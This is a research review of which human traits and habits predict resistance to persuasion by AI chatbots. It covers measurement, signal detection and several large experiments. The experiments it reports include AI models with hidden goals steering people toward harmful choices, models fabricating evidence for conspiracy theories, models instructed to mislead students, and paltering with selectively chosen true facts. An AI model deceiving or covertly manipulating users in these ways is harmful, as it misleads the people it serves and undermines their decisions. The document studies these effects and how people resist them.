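# Human Traits and Habits That Predict Resistance to AI Persuasion

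## What resistance to persuasion is and how it is measured

Resistance to persuasion is the tendency to keep a belief, an attitude or an intention when someone tries to change it. Psychologists have studied it for decades, mostly with human persuaders such as advertisers, campaigners and swindlers. Newer experiments use a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, as the persuader. Such a model is an AI persuader when someone has instructed or trained it to change what a person believes or does, usually in conversation. It is also adaptive, meaning that it responds to what the person has just said, unlike a leaflet or a television advertisement.

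AI persuaders succeed with many people and fail with many others. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), chatbots argued for positions on UK policy, and 48% of the people who initially opposed a position ended the conversation in favour of it. Chance and the topic partly explain why some people changed sides and others didn't, but people's own traits and habits may also matter, including whom they trust, how hard they think and whether they argue back.

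In experiments, resistance means a smaller shift towards the persuader's position, whether that position is true or false. Someone who still believes a conspiracy theory after an hour of good evidence against it is highly resistant, so resistance is not good in itself.

### Persuasion, manipulation, misinformation and false memory

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour, which makes it the broadest of these terms. In this study's account, rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons and leaves the person free to weigh them. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Deception, or deliberately causing a false belief,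 is a type of manipulation. Coercion differs because it forcibly restricts the person's options.

Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation. One influential proposal defines it as hidden influence, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points to nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure, which are obvious but which most people would still call manipulative. Other accounts define manipulation as trickery or as pressure. Someone might also manipulate people with accurate information by choosing which facts to present. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers disagree about how to distinguish manipulation from legitimate influence. A shift on a rating scale does not show which of the two produced it. Akbulut's team therefore counted a model's manipulative cues separately from the changes in people's beliefs and behaviour,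 and found that the number of cues did not consistently predict the size of the changes.

In *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025) define misinformation as information that is demonstrably false or otherwise misleading, whatever its source or intent. Content can therefore be misinformation even if nobody is using it to persuade. Their example is a *Chicago Tribune* headline about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. The headline was accurate but implied that the vaccine caused the death, for which there was no evidence at the time. They also judge that misinformation has very large effects on beliefs, considerably smaller effects on attitudes and small effects on intentions, so a result about belief is a poor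 guide to behaviour.

A false memory is a memory of something that did not happen, or that happened differently. The person may never have weighed a claim, as when a witness reads a wrong detail in an account of a theft and later recalls having seen it. Susceptibility to one kind of false memory does not even predict susceptibility to another. In *False Memory ≠ False Memory*, Ost, Blank and colleagues (2013) gave 120 people two tests, one for details absorbed from a misleading account of an event and one for words wrongly remembered from a list. Errors on the two tests were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.01 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). *Age-related changes in susceptibility to false memories in different tasks* (Devitt and Foster, 2025) reviews many such comparisons and describes the correlations as absent or at best weak.

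If two memory errors fail to predict each other in the same person, there is little reason to assume that someone who is good at spotting fake headlines will also resist persuasion by a chatbot. A headline is fixed and is either real or fake, while an AI persuader replies to objections and often argues about matters of opinion, so researchers have to test each case separately.

### Measuring a change of mind

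In the most common design, participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk with the persuader, and rate it again. A control group gives the same two ratings but does something else in between. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, usually adjusted for their starting ratings. If the persuaded group finishes at 58 and the control group at 50, the effect is 8 percentage points. People rarely give exactly the same rating twice, so without a control group researchers would mistake ordinary drift for persuasion.

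The measured effect of a persuasive conversation depends on what the control group does. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, control participants chatted with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic, so the effect includes everything that a persuasive conversation adds. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, control participants read information cards slanted towards one side, so the effect includes only what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. A smaller effect in that study would not show that its participants were harder to persuade.

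Measured resistance also depends on when people are asked for their opinion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of scale with 76,977 people and contacted some of them again a month later. Between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained. A single rating straight after the conversation would miss anyone who was persuaded but returned to their old opinion within weeks.

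Researchers can't tell how much of one person's change from 40 to 46 on a 100-point agreement scale came from the persuader and how much came from drift or careless answering. They can therefore estimate resistance only for groups, by comparing the average effect on people who score high on a trait with the average effect on people who score low. The scale can distort this comparison, because someone who starts at 90 can rise by only 10 points and will seem more resistant than someone who starts at 30. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points for people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points for people at the 75th. The researchers note that people who started higher had less room to move, which may explain part of the difference.

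Where questions have right answers, researchers can instead count how many people switch. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave students 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, recorded each answer with a confidence rating, and then had an AI argue with them about a few of the questions. Some students would switch even without the AI's arguments, because a student who is guessing might choose the other option the second time. The researchers set this chance rate at (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is the student's initial confidence from 0 to 1, so it falls from 50% for a student who is completely unsure to zero for one who is certain. On the last question of the first experiment, which they picked because the student was unsure of it, 79% of students adopted the AI's answer, compared with an average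 chance rate of 40%. The researchers also measured changes in confidence, which shows when students waver without switching.

Actions are a harder test of persuasion than ratings. Akbulut's team followed the final rating with two tasks, one asking for a commitment in principle and one involving money. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment about universal basic income (a regular cash payment to everyone), gives the strongest reason for caution about laboratory measures. A single open conversation with an AI inside a survey moved views by 0.36 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary across the sample), but eight weeks of covert persuasion had little effect. One possible explanation the researchers consider is that participants seldom came across a persuasive conversation during those weeks. An unchanged opinion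 may therefore reflect little exposure rather than resistance.

### Resistance without discernment

Studies of misinformation usually show people a mix of true and false headlines and ask how accurate each one is. The obvious score is the number of correct answers, but *News Consumption and Misinformation Recognition* (2026) points out that someone who believes every headline can get the same score as someone who believes none.

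Signal detection theory, which psychologists first developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates two things that the simple score runs together. Discernment is the ability to accept true claims and reject false ones. Response bias is a general leaning towards "true" or "false" regardless of the claim. Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, set out the calculation. Let *H* be the share of true claims that a person accepts and *F* the share of false claims that the person accepts. Then:

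*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −0.5 × [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes roughly +1 and 16% becomes roughly −1. A higher *d′* means better discernment. A positive *c* means a leaning towards "false", and a negative *c* means one towards "true".

Take a person who accepts 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones, and who then sits through a lesson in scepticism.

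| | True claims accepted (*H*) | False claims accepted (*F*) | z(*H*) | z(*F*) | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 80% | 40% | +0.84 | −0.25 | about 1.10 | −0.29 |
| After the lesson | 60% | 20% | +0.25 | −0.84 | about 1.10 | +0.29 |

After the lesson, the person falls for half as many false claims but also rejects 40% of true claims, up from 20%. The lesson has made the person more resistant to persuasion but no better at telling true claims from false ones. A teacher who tested only false claims would wrongly conclude that the lesson had worked.

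The distinction between discernment, the ability to tell real news from fake, and bias, a general readiness to call news fake, affects how findings should be interpreted. Cognitive reflection is the tendency to check and override a quick wrong answer. When Batailler and colleagues reanalysed two earlier studies, people who scored high on it had better discernment. They were also readier to call any headline fake, though this was statistically significant in only one of the two studies and in the combined data. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed studies of *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, two online games meant to build resistance to misinformation, and found that players called more news of all kinds false but got no better at discernment. A later and larger reanalysis by Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*,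 covered 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found instead that such training improved discernment without adding bias.

Researchers often estimate discernment by subtracting the average rating of false claims from the average rating of true ones. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke, in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, show that a shift in response bias alone can change this number. Suppose a very trusting person accepts 98% of true claims and 83% of false ones, a gap of 15 points. After a warning, the person accepts 71% of true claims and 29% of false ones, a gap of 42 points. The gap widens even though discernment, as measured by *d′*, stays at about 1.1. Higham's team recommend using the area under the curve (AUC) instead, which is the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, and is 50% for someone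 who is guessing.

Whether a result counts as a success can depend on the measure. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) taught people the persuasion strategies that false claims commonly use. The gap between average ratings did not grow significantly, but AUC rose from 76% to 80%, just enough to be statistically significant.

Most experiments with AI persuaders cannot make this separation because they test political opinions, which cannot be scored as right or wrong, so they measure only resistance. Jones's team could make it because they assigned their AI to argue sometimes for the right answer and sometimes for the wrong one.

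### Traits, training and the number of people needed

A trait can be correlated with resistance without causing it. Many studies have found that conservatives in the United States believe more misinformation than liberals do, but van der Linden and colleagues say it is unclear whether conservatives are more vulnerable or are simply targeted with more of it. Persuasion experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning messages, but researchers cannot randomly assign personalities, so other differences between people may still explain the results. For example, if people who enjoy effortful thinking change their views less, it may be because of that thinking or because they had more schooling and already knew the arguments.

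Teaching may fail to change a trait that protects people from persuasion, or change it too little to matter. Comparing people who took a critical thinking course with people who didn't can't show whether the teaching worked, because the two groups probably differed beforehand. Testing the same people before and after can also mislead, because practice with the test can raise scores. Random assignment deals with both problems. Guo's team randomly assigned 749 US adults to one of five conditions, including no briefing and a bare reminder to think about accuracy, and had everyone rate both true and false claims. Average belief in the true claims was almost identical in all five groups, between 5.08 and 5.09 on a scale of 1 to 7, so the training had not made people more distrustful in general.

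A moderator is a trait or condition that changes the size of an effect, and detecting one usually takes a large sample. Suppose 400 people take part in an experiment, and half of them hear a persuasive message. The average effect is a comparison between two groups of 200. To find out whether the message works less well on reflective people, researchers must split each group again, estimate one effect from 200 reflective people and another from 200 unreflective ones, and compare the two. Each estimate is less precise than the original, and the difference between them combines both errors, so the margin of error is twice as wide. Detecting a moderation as large as the average effect therefore takes four times as many people as detecting the average effect itself, and detecting one half that size takes sixteen times as many.

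The first experiment by Jones and colleagues illustrates this arithmetic, although it used conditions that the researchers assigned rather than a personality trait. Students' confidence moved 14.0 points further towards an AI with a perfect record than towards one that had been right half the time (p = .026). A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no true difference, and researchers conventionally look for a value below .05. The team also tested whether the benefit of arguing for the truth depended on the AI's record. The estimate from the same 84 conversations was nearly the same size, 13.9 points, but the p-value was .296 because the standard error, which measures an estimate's uncertainty, was about 13 points instead of about 6.

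Detecting correlations between traits also takes large samples. Devitt and Foster calculated that they needed 150 people in each age group for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.20. The studies that had found a link between two of their memory tasks reported an average correlation of 0.13, which would take more than 350 people per group to detect with the same probability.

Small studies of moderators miss real differences, so finding no significant moderation in a few hundred people is weak evidence that a trait is irrelevant. Testing many traits at once raises the risk of false positives. If no trait has a real effect, 14 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold still have about a 51% chance of producing at least one. Hackenburg and colleagues tested 14 characteristics in their 2026 experiments, and after correction for the number of tests, only initial attitude and prior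 knowledge of the issue were significant moderators. Both moderated the size of the AI's advantage over human persuaders, which is different from how much the AI moved people.

### A questionnaire for persuadability

Researchers would save themselves much of this trouble if a questionnaire could say in advance who is easy to persuade. The best-known attempt in this literature is the Susceptibility to Persuasion scale, or StP-II, which Modic, Anderson and Palomäki (2018), in *We will make you like our research*, built mainly to study why people go along with scams. They pooled items from nine existing questionnaires, gave them to 779 online workers and cut the collection down to 54 items in ten groups. (A brief version has 30.)

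The ten groups cover different things. Some concern impulse: whether people consider future consequences, how much self-control they have, how much they seek new and intense experiences, and how they feel about financial and ethical risks. Others are social, such as sensitivity to other people's opinions, the wish to be like others or to avoid it, and the wish to own or choose unusual things. The rest measure the need to be consistent, attitudes towards advertising, and need for cognition, which is the tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking. A total score therefore combines several reasons a person might give in, so two people with the same total may have little in common.

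Modic's team then tested the scale on 6,609 people who had answered an advertisement on the BBC Future website. Respondents said which of ten kinds of scam they had come across, how believable each had seemed, and whether they had replied or lost anything. People with higher scores found scams more believable, but the correlation was only about 0.25, and the total score accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in believability. The study relied on people's recollections of past scams and did not try to persuade them of anything. Of these volunteers, 71% were men and 76% had a university degree. Modic and colleagues say that their data cannot show whether the scale is useful outside fraud. Jones's team have since given the scale to students who had just been arguing with an AI, and those with a high need for cognition resisted best.

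## How AI systems persuade and how far they move people

In conversation, AI systems persuade people mostly by quickly supplying relevant factual claims, some of them wrong. In the largest experiments, such a conversation moved people by roughly 9 to 13 points on a 100-point scale. Personal data and psychological tactics, which many researchers expected to be the main danger, have usually added much less.

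### Facts in quantity

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, took part in the experiments behind most of these figures. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had UK adults discuss political issues with one of 19 AI models, which argued for one of 707 positions. People could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

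The researchers gave each model one of eight instructions, chosen at random. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, 27% more and the largest effect of any instruction. Two techniques that human campaigners use did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Moral reframing presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing is a long, non-judgmental conversation about personal experience. Both may still work well for human persuaders, since the experiments tested only how AI models use them.

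Hackenburg's team define a conversation's information density as the number of checkable claims it contains. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and for 75% among models that commercial developers had trained. This is strong evidence but not quite proof that more claims make a conversation more persuasive, because the researchers randomised the instructions and the training rather than the number of claims, and an instruction to use evidence may change a conversation in other ways.

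Post-training, which is any further training after a model has learned to predict text, also raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. The most effective method used a second AI, called a reward model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the system wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that open-source models achieved without it, and made a small model about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o, a far larger commercial system. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points from this method.

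A model's size mattered less than its post-training. Using ten times as much computing power in initial training was associated with a gain of 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart. Running a highly persuasive AI may therefore not be limited to a few rich companies.

Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the most persuasive settings lowered that figure. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use facts and evidence, and 78% of the time under other instructions. One explanation in AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* is that a model asked for more and more facts runs out of reliable ones and starts using weaker ones. The errors themselves did not seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate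 claims but persuaded people no better.

Hackenburg's team also estimated that a persuader combining the best model, instruction, training and personal data could move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.1 points. Such an AI would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them would be inaccurate.

### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

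If AI persuades by supplying facts quickly, it should beat even skilled people, who can't type that fast. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in 2026 experiments where 6,923 people held text conversations without being told whether their partner was a human or an AI. The human persuaders were debaters and canvassers. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

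| Human persuaders | How far they moved people (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. The researchers also estimated each human persuader's effect separately and found nobody who reliably beat the AI.

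The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly their message length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Under these limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. People rated its arguments about 12 points weaker and said they had learned less, while their sense of being understood fell by only about 7 points. Long, rapid messages may also leave people less chance to argue back. The slowed AI still changed people's views as much as the best human group did, so a slower conversation would reduce the pressure on someone without removing it.

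People were bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. People's feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Relying on sensing that something is wrong during a conversation therefore looks like a weak defence.

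In the last experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation about the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. These sums are small, and someone deciding on a monthly donation might be much harder to persuade.

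### Personal data and personal replies

People have long feared that AI systems will tailor their arguments to each person's age, politics and background. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence for this. Its 900 participants held short debates with either a human or GPT-4, and some opponents received demographic information about the participant. When GPT-4 had that information and the human and AI were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time (confidence interval about 56% to 72%).

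That result compares an AI that has personal data with human opponents, so it combines any advantage from the data with any from GPT-4 itself. Measuring what the data add requires comparing the same AI with and without them. Salvi and colleagues' design allowed this comparison, but it divided 900 people among 12 conditions, and about 75 people per condition is too few to measure a small difference well.

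*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of persuading people with GPT-4. In two experiments with 3,681 Americans, one on immigration and one on teachers' political views in the classroom, GPT-4 argued against each person's starting position. Some people read a single message, either generic or tailored to their traits and beliefs. Others had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 either argued directly or used motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that helps people find their own reasons to change. All four approaches moved people by about 2.5 to 4 points, and neither tailoring nor conversation clearly beat the generic message. The researchers had expected the generic message to be the weakest and motivational interviewing the strongest.

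Argyle's team could detect differences of 2 points or more, so they might have missed a smaller benefit. The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were large enough to find one. Giving a model personal data added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method of using the data added more than 1 point. The researchers tried putting people's own written explanations of their views into the model's instructions, and they tried training models on personal details such as age, gender and party. For political opinions, then, the evidence favours a small benefit from tailoring. (Messages matched to personality are a separate question.)

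The two teams disagree about whether conversation is more persuasive than a single message. Hackenburg's team found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 2.9 points more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and the gap for GPT-4.5 was 3.6 points. Argyle's team should have been able to detect gaps of that size but did not. The studies' designs may explain the difference. Argyle's team checked that the arguments were similar in content across their conditions, and if conversation persuades mainly by conveying more facts, similar content would remove much of its advantage. They also used an older model and two very divisive issues, either of which could have mattered.

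Tailoring uses what the persuader knows about someone in advance, while adapting uses the person's replies. Suppose a woman says she opposes a carbon tax because it would hurt poor households. A tailored message might be based on her age and party, while an adaptive persuader would answer her point about poor households, perhaps by describing how a government could give the revenue to them.

In the 2025 experiments, the models without personal data still read everything that people typed. The gain of 0.43 points therefore measures only what a profile adds to a conversation that already adapts to the person. The gain from conversation over a fixed message includes the effect of adapting, but also the effects of more time and more claims. To isolate the effect of adapting, researchers would need to compare a normal conversation with one that is just as long and has as many facts but ignores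 the person's replies, which none of these experiments did.

Hiding one's age or politics from a chatbot probably offers little protection against political persuasion, because the person's objections still come up in the conversation.

### Arguing for conspiracy theories

The experiments on political opinions don't show whether AI is better at persuading people of the truth than of falsehoods. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued for or against it. The researchers' automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

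The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. Its arguments for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points and its arguments against lowered belief by 12.1 points, and chance could explain the difference in size between the two effects. The ordinary GPT-4o, with OpenAI's safeguards, produced nearly the same results and tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where the researchers told it to. There was no control group, but earlier studies with this method had found almost no change among people who talked to an AI about something else.

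Large changes of mind, however, were more often toward the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Yet people in the first two experiments rated the AI's arguments higher when it promoted the theory, and they said it had told them more that was new. An AI that misleads people may therefore leave them more satisfied than one that corrects them.

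Corrections worked well in the first experiment, lowering belief by 19.2 points on average and leaving people 5.8 points more sceptical than at the start. One participant began 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, rose to 99% after GPT-4o supplied made-up evidence, and fell to 10% after a second conversation in which the AI rebutted the false claims. But the researchers immediately told participants that the AI had misled them and which of its claims were false, and people who meet a dishonest chatbot outside a study will seldom get that kind of help.

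In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it was on. Arguing against conspiracy theories lowered belief by 11.0 points, about as much as before, but arguing for them raised belief by only 4.6 points. Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the AI did not promote the theory and often argued against it. Even when the AI did as instructed, its effect was only 64% of the unrestricted version's.

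The restriction did not completely stop the AI from misleading people. A persuader can choose suggestive facts, leave out the context and let the listener draw a false conclusion, which the researchers call paltering. The quarter of ordinary GPT-4o conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief in the conspiracy theory by 11.5 points. Someone who checked every claim in such a conversation could find most of them correct and still come away with a false belief.

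Newer models differed sharply when the researchers allowed them to invent evidence.

| Model told to promote the theory | Change in belief (points) | Share of its claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 followed the instruction in only 21% of conversations and argued against the theory in most of the others, so how easily a person is misled depends heavily on which model the persuader uses. Among the three models that usually followed the instruction, the one that made the fewest false claims had the largest effect. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but this fits the earlier finding that fabrication adds little to an AI's persuasiveness.

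People were also more careful in public than in private. Participants wrote a social media post about their theory and said how likely they would be to share it. The posts were not published. Hearing the case against the theory reduced the share of people willing to post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points. Hearing the case for it increased that share by at most 8.8 points across models, and even that increase was not statistically significant.

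### Hidden aims and manipulative tactics

In the studies described so far, the AI openly argued for a position, but in ordinary life a chatbot might claim to help someone choose a product while secretly favouring one option. Akbulut and colleagues tested a version of this with Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, on the topics of public policy, investments and food supplements. The model had a hidden goal in every case, and in one condition it was also instructed to use manipulative tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency.

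In the policy conversations, those instructions raised the share of replies containing a manipulative tactic from 8.8% to 30.3%. The instructions often made no significant difference to what people believed or did. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change towards the AI's side, although attempts to turn people against another group were associated with more. These are correlations, and a model might use guilt because someone is already resisting.

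The subject of the conversation mattered more. Compared with reading one-sided information cards, talking to the AI made people more likely to change their minds about an investment and to stake bonus money on it. On public policy, it made them more willing to sign a petition but not significantly more willing to donate. The effects were weakest for health, where the AI did not significantly increase either behaviour the researchers measured. The health cards were unusually persuasive, which left the AI less room to do better, and people found the AI repetitive on that subject, so the result doesn't show that people are more careful about their health. Indian participants differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. A defence that works for one subject and country may therefore fail for another.

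In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 participants to imagine either buying something, such as a fitness tracker, or facing an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario had one option that was good for the participant and three that were harmful. Participants rated the options, then talked to one of three versions of GPT-4o. One was meant to help, one had a hidden goal of steering them to a particular harmful option, and one had the same goal plus a list of established manipulation tactics.

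In the emotional scenarios, people shifted to a harmful option in 42% of cases with either manipulative version, compared with 13% with the helpful one. In the financial scenarios, the figure was about 60% with either manipulative version, compared with 28% with the helpful one according to the paper's results, or 36% according to its abstract. A hidden goal was therefore enough to do harm, and adding the list of tactics barely increased the number of bad decisions.

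The tactics may have made people more suspicious. In the financial scenarios, 13% of people whose AI had only a hidden goal mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 29% of those whose AI also had the list of tactics. Even so, at least three quarters of people in every manipulative condition found the AI helpful. The experiment was small and the choices were imaginary, so its percentages are a poor guide to how often people would make mistakes with their own money. It is better evidence that people often fail to notice when an assistant is working against them.

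### Outside the laboratory

All these experiments paid people to talk to a stranger or a machine. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that the difficult part of persuasion is getting someone's attention. Few people would choose to spend 15 minutes discussing government policy with a campaign's chatbot. Discussing their 2025 results, Hackenburg and colleagues similarly note that the long, fact-filled conversations that persuade best may also be the hardest to arrange in ordinary life. Google DeepMind (2026) also warns that people's behavior in its manipulation studies does not necessarily predict their behavior elsewhere.

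The weak result of the eight-week field experiment on universal basic income supports this view. Cost estimates also suggest that AI would be useful to campaigns but not revolutionary. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That is a saving of about a quarter to a half.

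The effects also fade. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from their 2026 experiments, five to ten months after the policy conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. A lasting shift of 1.9 points from one conversation could still matter in a close election if enough people had that conversation.

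In late 2025, AISI saw little sign that anyone was using AI systems for malicious persuasion on a large scale. In 2026, Hackenburg's team cited reports of political campaigns and covert influence operations using AI to hold two-way text conversations with the public. These reports are some evidence that persuaders have begun using the method, but they do not show how many people's minds it has changed.

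Simon's objection is weaker against a chatbot that people already use than against a persuader who has to find an audience. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and they start those conversations themselves. If a company gave such a chatbot a hidden preference, the chatbot would already have people's attention. Researchers don't know whether the effects of many short conversations over months add up to a lasting change or fade, as the effects of a single conversation do.

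## Trust in the AI and confidence in one's own answer

Whether someone takes advice depends largely on how reliable the adviser seems and how sure the person already is of their own answer. Psychologists found this with human advisers, and it also holds for AI systems. But people are often sure of wrong answers, and they seldom learn to discount an unreliable AI adviser unless someone shows them the correct ones.

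Trust is an attitude, such as the belief that an adviser is competent or means well, while reliance is doing what the adviser recommends. Trust usually encourages reliance, but a driver who thinks little of a navigation app may still follow it through an unfamiliar city because they have nothing better. Similarly, someone can tell a researcher that they distrust AI and still do what a chatbot suggests.

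### Learning from an adviser's mistakes

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments to test whether people learn to ignore an AI that keeps giving bad advice. In the first three, students answered the 30 two-option questions alone and then discussed five of them with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, for up to five minutes each. In the instructions, the researchers called the model only "an advisor" and warned that it might not always be correct.

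The first four conversations gave the AI a track record. It argued for the correct answer every time with some students, half the time with others, and never with the rest. It supported each student's answer in two of these conversations and opposed it in the other two, so students couldn't judge the AI by how often it agreed with them. In the fifth conversation, the AI always opposed the student's answer, and the researchers counted how many students switched.

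In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after each conversation. The second experiment, with 128 students, left that step out. In the third, 420 students were randomly assigned to see the correct answers or not, and the AI had the much harder final task of talking students out of the correct answer they were surest of. The table shows how many students switched to the AI's answer in the last conversation.

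| Students' initial confidence | Saw correct answers? | AI always right before | AI right half the time before | AI always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (about 21%) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Low (about 23%) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| High (about 95%) | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| High (about 95%) | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

Students who saw the correct answers learned to discount a bad adviser. Students who didn't see them were just as likely to follow an AI that had been wrong four times in a row as one that had been right four times. In the third experiment, the consistently wrong AI talked 48% of these students out of a correct answer they had been almost certain of, when chance alone would have made about 3% switch. (The gap between 48% and 38% is small enough to be chance.)

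Even when shown the correct answers, students only partly learned to distrust the AI. After seeing it fail four times, 61% of the students who were unsure of their own answer still took its advice. The AI's success rate was statistically indistinguishable from chance only among students who had seen its errors and were very sure of their own answer. The rate in that group was still 21%, and a larger sample might well have shown a real effect.

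People can follow advice from an AI they consider unreliable. In the first experiment, students who used the consistently wrong AI rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the consistently right one, yet most of them followed its final advice. Someone had instructed the AI to mislead them, but they thought it about equally likely that it was making honest mistakes. People who mistake deception for error may keep consulting an AI that is set up to mislead them.

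Students who never saw the correct answers could still tell good advice from bad to some extent. In the second experiment's first four conversations, the consistently wrong AI persuaded 53% of the students who disagreed with it, while the consistently right one persuaded 83%. But students who resisted false claims early on did not become warier of the AI that made them. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the AI was unreliable.

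Earlier research found that people can sometimes judge a human adviser without ever learning the right answers. When the question is the year of a historical event, for example, a wildly wrong guess suggests that the adviser is unreliable. A choice between two options offers no such clue, and an AI can give a plausible explanation for a strange answer. Answers to many everyday chatbot questions are also hard to judge, because people ask about things they don't know and may wait years to find out whether advice about a diet or a career was good.

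Feedback also doesn't fully protect people from wrong advice when an AI's errors are unpredictable. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people short problems that tempt them into a quick wrong answer. Most of the 1,372 participants could consult a ChatGPT assistant, which the researchers had secretly set to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one at random. In the last of the three experiments, people earned money for right answers and learned after each problem whether they had been right, but wrong advice still lowered their accuracy. When an assistant errs at random, people can't use its mistake on one problem to predict whether it will be wrong on the next, so feedback can only teach them to be more careful in general.

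### Arguments or deference

People might follow an AI because its arguments convince them or because they assume that a computer knows best. The third experiment by Jones and colleagues helps separate these explanations. Half of the students had no conversation and saw only one line, in which "the LLM Assistant" named an answer as correct without giving a reason. This line persuaded 17% of students, while a full conversation persuaded 42%, so most of the AI's success came from what it wrote rather than from deference.

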